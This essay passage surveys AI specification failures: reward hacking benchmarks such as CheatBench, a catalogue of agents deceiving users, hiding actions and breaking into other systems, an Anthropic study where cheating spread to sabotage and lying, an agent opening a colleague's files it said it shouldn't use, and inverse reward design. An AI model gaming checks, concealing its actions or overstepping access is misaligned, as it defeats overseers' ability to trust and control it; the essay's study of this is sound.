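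They also propose two remedies. One is to stop the system from changing anything the specification leaves out. In the care home this would be safe but useless, because keeping the 80 hours of company would leave no hours to add to cleaning.

The other is to keep updating the specification so that it counts whatever people most want more of at the moment. When the home has 20 hours of cleaning and 80 of company, an extra hour of cleaning is worth about twice as much as an extra hour of company, so it is sensible to count only cleaning for now. At 50 hours each, the managers should stop the program. This works only if they check often relative to how fast the program moves, and if the program doesn't waste resources. They also have to notice changes in the residents' company, which they left out because it was hard to measure.

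A specification can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for a step towards a goal can stop a system from ever reaching it. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1,000 points for each parcel it delivers and then needs 1,000 steps to fetch the next one, so it averages about 1 point per step. Because the robot has to load a parcel before delivering it, its designers add 50 points for every step it holds one. The best policy is now to load a parcel and keep it forever.

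### Agents that cheat

AI agents can now search files, write software and use the internet, so they have far more ways to score well without doing the work. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 safety benchmarks. One of them records how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these results, among others:

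| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan explains that models often learn to cheat in training. If a model is rewarded for passing a check, it can learn to pass the check without doing the task. Gray Swan thinks the cheating rate should be very close to zero because agents have many chances to cheat each day. If an agent had 50 chances a day and an independent 0.8 per cent probability of cheating on each, it would cheat at least once on about a third of days.

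*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test from the Center for AI Safety. Each task contains a clue that leads to a way of cheating. In one, an agent has to work out a photograph's location from what is visible in it, and the prompt tells the agent to get the highest score it can. Hidden data in the image file points to another file containing the correct coordinates. Noticing the clue is allowed, but trying to read the second file counts as cheating. In another task, the agent has to find the factors of a number in a job interview that forbids using code.

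The researchers tested nine agents and averaged the results over ten categories of task. One category instead measured how far agents shifted their estimates towards the user's opinions. The averages ranged from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok 4.7. Both did better on Gray Swan's test, so the numbers depend a lot on the scenarios.

An agent that opens the file of coordinates is literally following its instruction to get the highest score. Phan and colleagues answer that people leave many expectations unstated, and that an interviewer, for example, doesn't have to list every forbidden action. They also found that adding a sentence such as "Don't cheat!" to the prompts could reduce cheating a lot but didn't reliably prevent it. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher, meaning that it cheated more, when told to submit its own work.

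An incomplete prompt therefore can't be the whole explanation. The agents' training presumably rewarded them for passing checks, and one sentence in a prompt doesn't undo that. When the user's specification differs from the one an agent learned in training, the agent may follow the one from training.

Agents have also done this outside tests. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and deceived somebody or hid what it had done. In July 2026, during an evaluation with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's agents compromised research infrastructure and then broke into another company's systems. OpenAI identified reward gaming as a contributing factor.

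The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. The UK AI Security Institute found no connection and blamed developers' training methods, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. But Phan and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than recent ones. The older models discovered fewer of the clues and acted on fewer of those they did discover. Whether a model can find a way to cheat may depend mostly on its capability, and whether it then cheats may depend on its training.

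### The wrong goal or no stable goal?

All of this assumes that a system that looks irrational is competently pursuing the wrong goal. It might instead not be pursuing any stable goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how much each cause contributes to language models' mistakes.

They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 10 and three models each try four times:

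| Answers | Average squared error | Bias² | Variance | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 100% |
| 10, 16, 10, 16 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 50% |

The model that always answers 13 is consistently wrong, while the one that alternates between 7 and 13 is right on average but makes errors just as large. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". For multiple-choice questions, they used a related formula based on probabilities.

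The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was partly because hard questions take longer, but even on the same question, attempts with longer than usual reasoning were much less consistent, though about as accurate.

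Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though that last trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which means they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

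The measure is a ratio, so it can rise even when a model becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance falls from 2 to 1, the share of error due to variance rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The models in the study are also well out of date.

A bigger limitation is that the tasks had clear right answers, so the stated objective was close to what people wanted. The researchers acknowledge this, and divide bias into the part caused by a model failing to follow its training objective and the part caused by the objective being wrong. They worry that where people specify objectives badly, the second part would come to dominate as models improve. In the care home, for example, a better scheduling program would produce less random variation but would still end up with 100 hours of cleaning.

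Several observations can help distinguish the two explanations:

| Observation | If the system pursues the wrong goal | If it has no stable goal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the task many times | the same failure keeps coming back | the failures differ |
| Combine many attempts | the error remains | much of the error averages out |
| Look at the specified score | failures tend to score well | failures tend to score badly |
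| Change what earns points and retrain | the behaviour changes to match | there is no reason to expect a match |

The boat clearly fits the first explanation, because a boat steering at random would not keep hitting three targets just as they reappeared, or outscore human players. By contrast, when Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, it gave a different response nearly every time, which looks much more like a system with no stable goal.

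Cheating agents are harder to classify. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each cheated in every run of at least five *CheatBench* categories, which can't be random. Random slips also don't usually come with a justification, but *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) reports that 72 per cent of the reward-hacking episodes in another benchmark included an explicit rationale.

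AI agents that cheat seem to have tendencies that are strong in particular settings, rather than one goal that holds everywhere. An agent whose only goal was to maximise its score would presumably cheat wherever it could. Claude Fable 5.1, however, cheated on all its tasks for business clients but on only 2 per cent of board games. Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 42 per cent with its own developer's harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, and 97 per cent with a general-purpose one. Changing one sentence in a chess prompt also greatly reduced cheating.

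GPT-6 Astra cheated on 55 per cent of its client tasks. This average could mean that it cheats every time on about half of the tasks, or about half the time on all of them. To find out, researchers would have to run each task many times and compare the results.

An Anthropic experiment suggests that learning to cheat can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and tried to sabotage code for the safety study itself. After more training, it behaved well in conversation but still badly in programming. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was allowed, it developed much less of this bad behaviour, so the reward for cheating did not by itself determine what else the model learned.

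### Is "irrational" the right word?

People call someone irrational for pursuing their own goals badly, or for having goals that make no sense to anyone else. The boat was irrational only in the second sense. A model whose answers vary for no reason is closer to the first, but "unreliable" describes it better because it may not be failing at any goal of its own.

In these tests, Claude Opus 5 showed the irrationality that looked most human. Its task was to design a protein so that a manager could assess its ability. After seven of its designs were rejected, it found a colleague's designs and wrote that it shouldn't look at them because using someone else's work would misrepresent its abilities. Its next command opened the file. Philosophers call acting against one's own judgement weakness of will. That description fits only if what the model wrote was a judgement that normally guides its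 actions, and opening the file is a reason to doubt that it was.

### Treating a specification as evidence

A specification that leaves something out is incomplete data about what its designers want. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that a robot should treat its stated objective as an observation from which to infer the true objective, rather than as the definition of what to do.

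In one example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt paths, so her specification doesn't penalise lava. If the robot later comes across lava and follows the specification literally, it drives straight through and is destroyed.

The method assumes that designers tend to choose specifications that work well in the situations they have in mind. In symbols,

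P(specification | true wishes) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is how good the resulting behaviour would be in those situations, judged by the designer's true wishes. The number β is larger for designers who are better at writing specifications. Bayes' rule then turns this around to give the probability of each possible set of wishes, given the specification.

To see what happens with lava, suppose Alice's true wishes give a path the value

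(w₁ × targets reached) + (w₂ × squares of grass) + (w₃ × squares of lava).

There was no lava where Alice tested the robot, so the last term was zero whatever w₃ was. Her specification would have worked equally well there whether she hated lava or didn't mind it. The robot therefore learns nothing about w₃ from the specification and keeps its prior probabilities for w₃.

The robot still has to decide which way to go. Suppose each step costs 1 point, the direct route takes 5 steps and crosses one square of lava, and the way round takes 9:

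| Route | If lava is harmless | If lava costs 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| Straight through | −5 | −105 |
| Round the lava | −9 | −9 |

A robot that plans for the worst case goes round the lava, while one that maximises its average score goes straight through if it assigns a probability below 4 per cent to lava being harmful. The inference only establishes that the robot doesn't know whether lava is harmful, and its caution comes from the planning rule and the prior.

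Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used risk-averse planning, and their robot avoided the lava in grid simulations. In another test, one sensor classified some squares as the target and another classified them as grass. The sensors had always agreed during training, so the robot had no basis for relying on only one, and it went to a target that both identified. The robot that followed its stated goal literally went to the doubtful squares.

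The same reasoning would help in the care home. If the scheduling program took into account that the managers wrote its specification when there were only 20 hours of cleaning and 80 of company, it could infer that they wanted more cleaning at that point, but not that they wanted no company at all.

A robot that avoids everything new would be annoying, because it would refuse to cross a new carpet as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention the obvious improvement, which is to ask Alice. The method also needs a prior over what she might want. The follow-up *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes this prior its only assumption about the possible true objectives. If every hypothesis in the prior ignores the residents' company, the robot cannot infer from the specification that company matters.

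The robot also has to know which situations the designer was thinking of. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that, once we know the designers' true wishes, the specification gives no further information about the environment the system will work in. Real designers know something about that environment, so a specification can contain clues about it, but Alice didn't know there would be lava.

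### Can behaviour show what people want?

Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, is to work out what people want by watching what they do. But people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that we cannot separate a person's preferences from their errors using behaviour alone, even if we prefer simple explanations.

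Suppose Marta leaves work every evening at six and misses the 6.10 train. Here are four explanations:

| What Marta wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| to catch the train | badly |
| to miss the train | well |
| nothing at all | she would do the same whatever she wanted |
| to do exactly what she does at each moment | perfectly |

All four fit what she does, and watching her for another year wouldn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, and the problem still remains.

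To see why, let R be what a person wants and let p be their planner, meaning all the reasoning, habits and mistakes that turn wants into behaviour. Then

behaviour = p(R).

Now define −p as the planner that does whatever p would do with the opposite wants. Applying it to −R reverses the wants twice, so

(−p)(−R) = p(R).

A person who wants the opposite of everything we think they want, and has the opposite planner, behaves in exactly the same way.

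Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't help if simplicity means having a short program, as it does in Solomonoff induction. Adding two minus signs to a program barely changes its length, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. The last two explanations in the table are even simpler. They contain little more than a description of Marta's behaviour, and any explanation has to contain enough information to produce that behaviour.

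This makes the result worse than the no-free-lunch theorem, which no longer applies if simple truths are more likely than complicated ones. Without assumptions about how people plan, a machine designed to serve Marta could make a choice at least half as bad for her as the worst possible mistake.

The claim that the ordinary explanation is longer than the strange ones is less secure, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture. Their main reason is that a full account of someone's mistakes needs a lot of detail. For example, experimenters found that irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A good explanation would have to include that difference and thousands of others. The reason is plausible, but nobody has measured the lengths of the explanations.

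One reply is that program length depends on the programming language, which was also a problem for Solomonoff's method. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their result to languages in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. Designing a language to favour the right explanation would just build the missing assumption into the language.

We could also ask Marta whether she wants to catch the train, but her answer is more behaviour to interpret. Someone who wanted to miss the train and get sympathy would also say yes.

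The best reply is that people work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. Hardly anyone who saw Marta running along the platform and swearing would think she wanted to miss her train. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this too, and conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. A machine can't learn these from observation alone, but its designers could build them in. Armstrong and Mindermann are optimistic that a few might be enough, with data supplying the rest.

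Inverse reward design already assumes that the designer, Alice, was trying to get what she wanted. Its formula multiplies β by V, which depends on her true wishes. If we reverse the wishes and make β negative, the two minus signs cancel and the formula gives the same probabilities. The method rules this out by assuming that β is positive. Nobody could prove this from Alice's specification, but it would be unreasonable to doubt it.

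Stronger assumptions are riskier. Many methods for inferring what people want from their behavior assume that people choose better options more often and that their mistakes are random. This works for someone who occasionally misses a train. But if Marta misses her train every evening because she always underestimates the walk, such a method will infer that she doesn't much want to catch it.

The result applies to machines as well as people. Someone who saw only the boat's movements could say that it was pursuing points well or that it was pursuing victory extremely badly. OpenAI could choose between these explanations because it knew what score it had trained the agent on, but nobody has a record like that for Marta.
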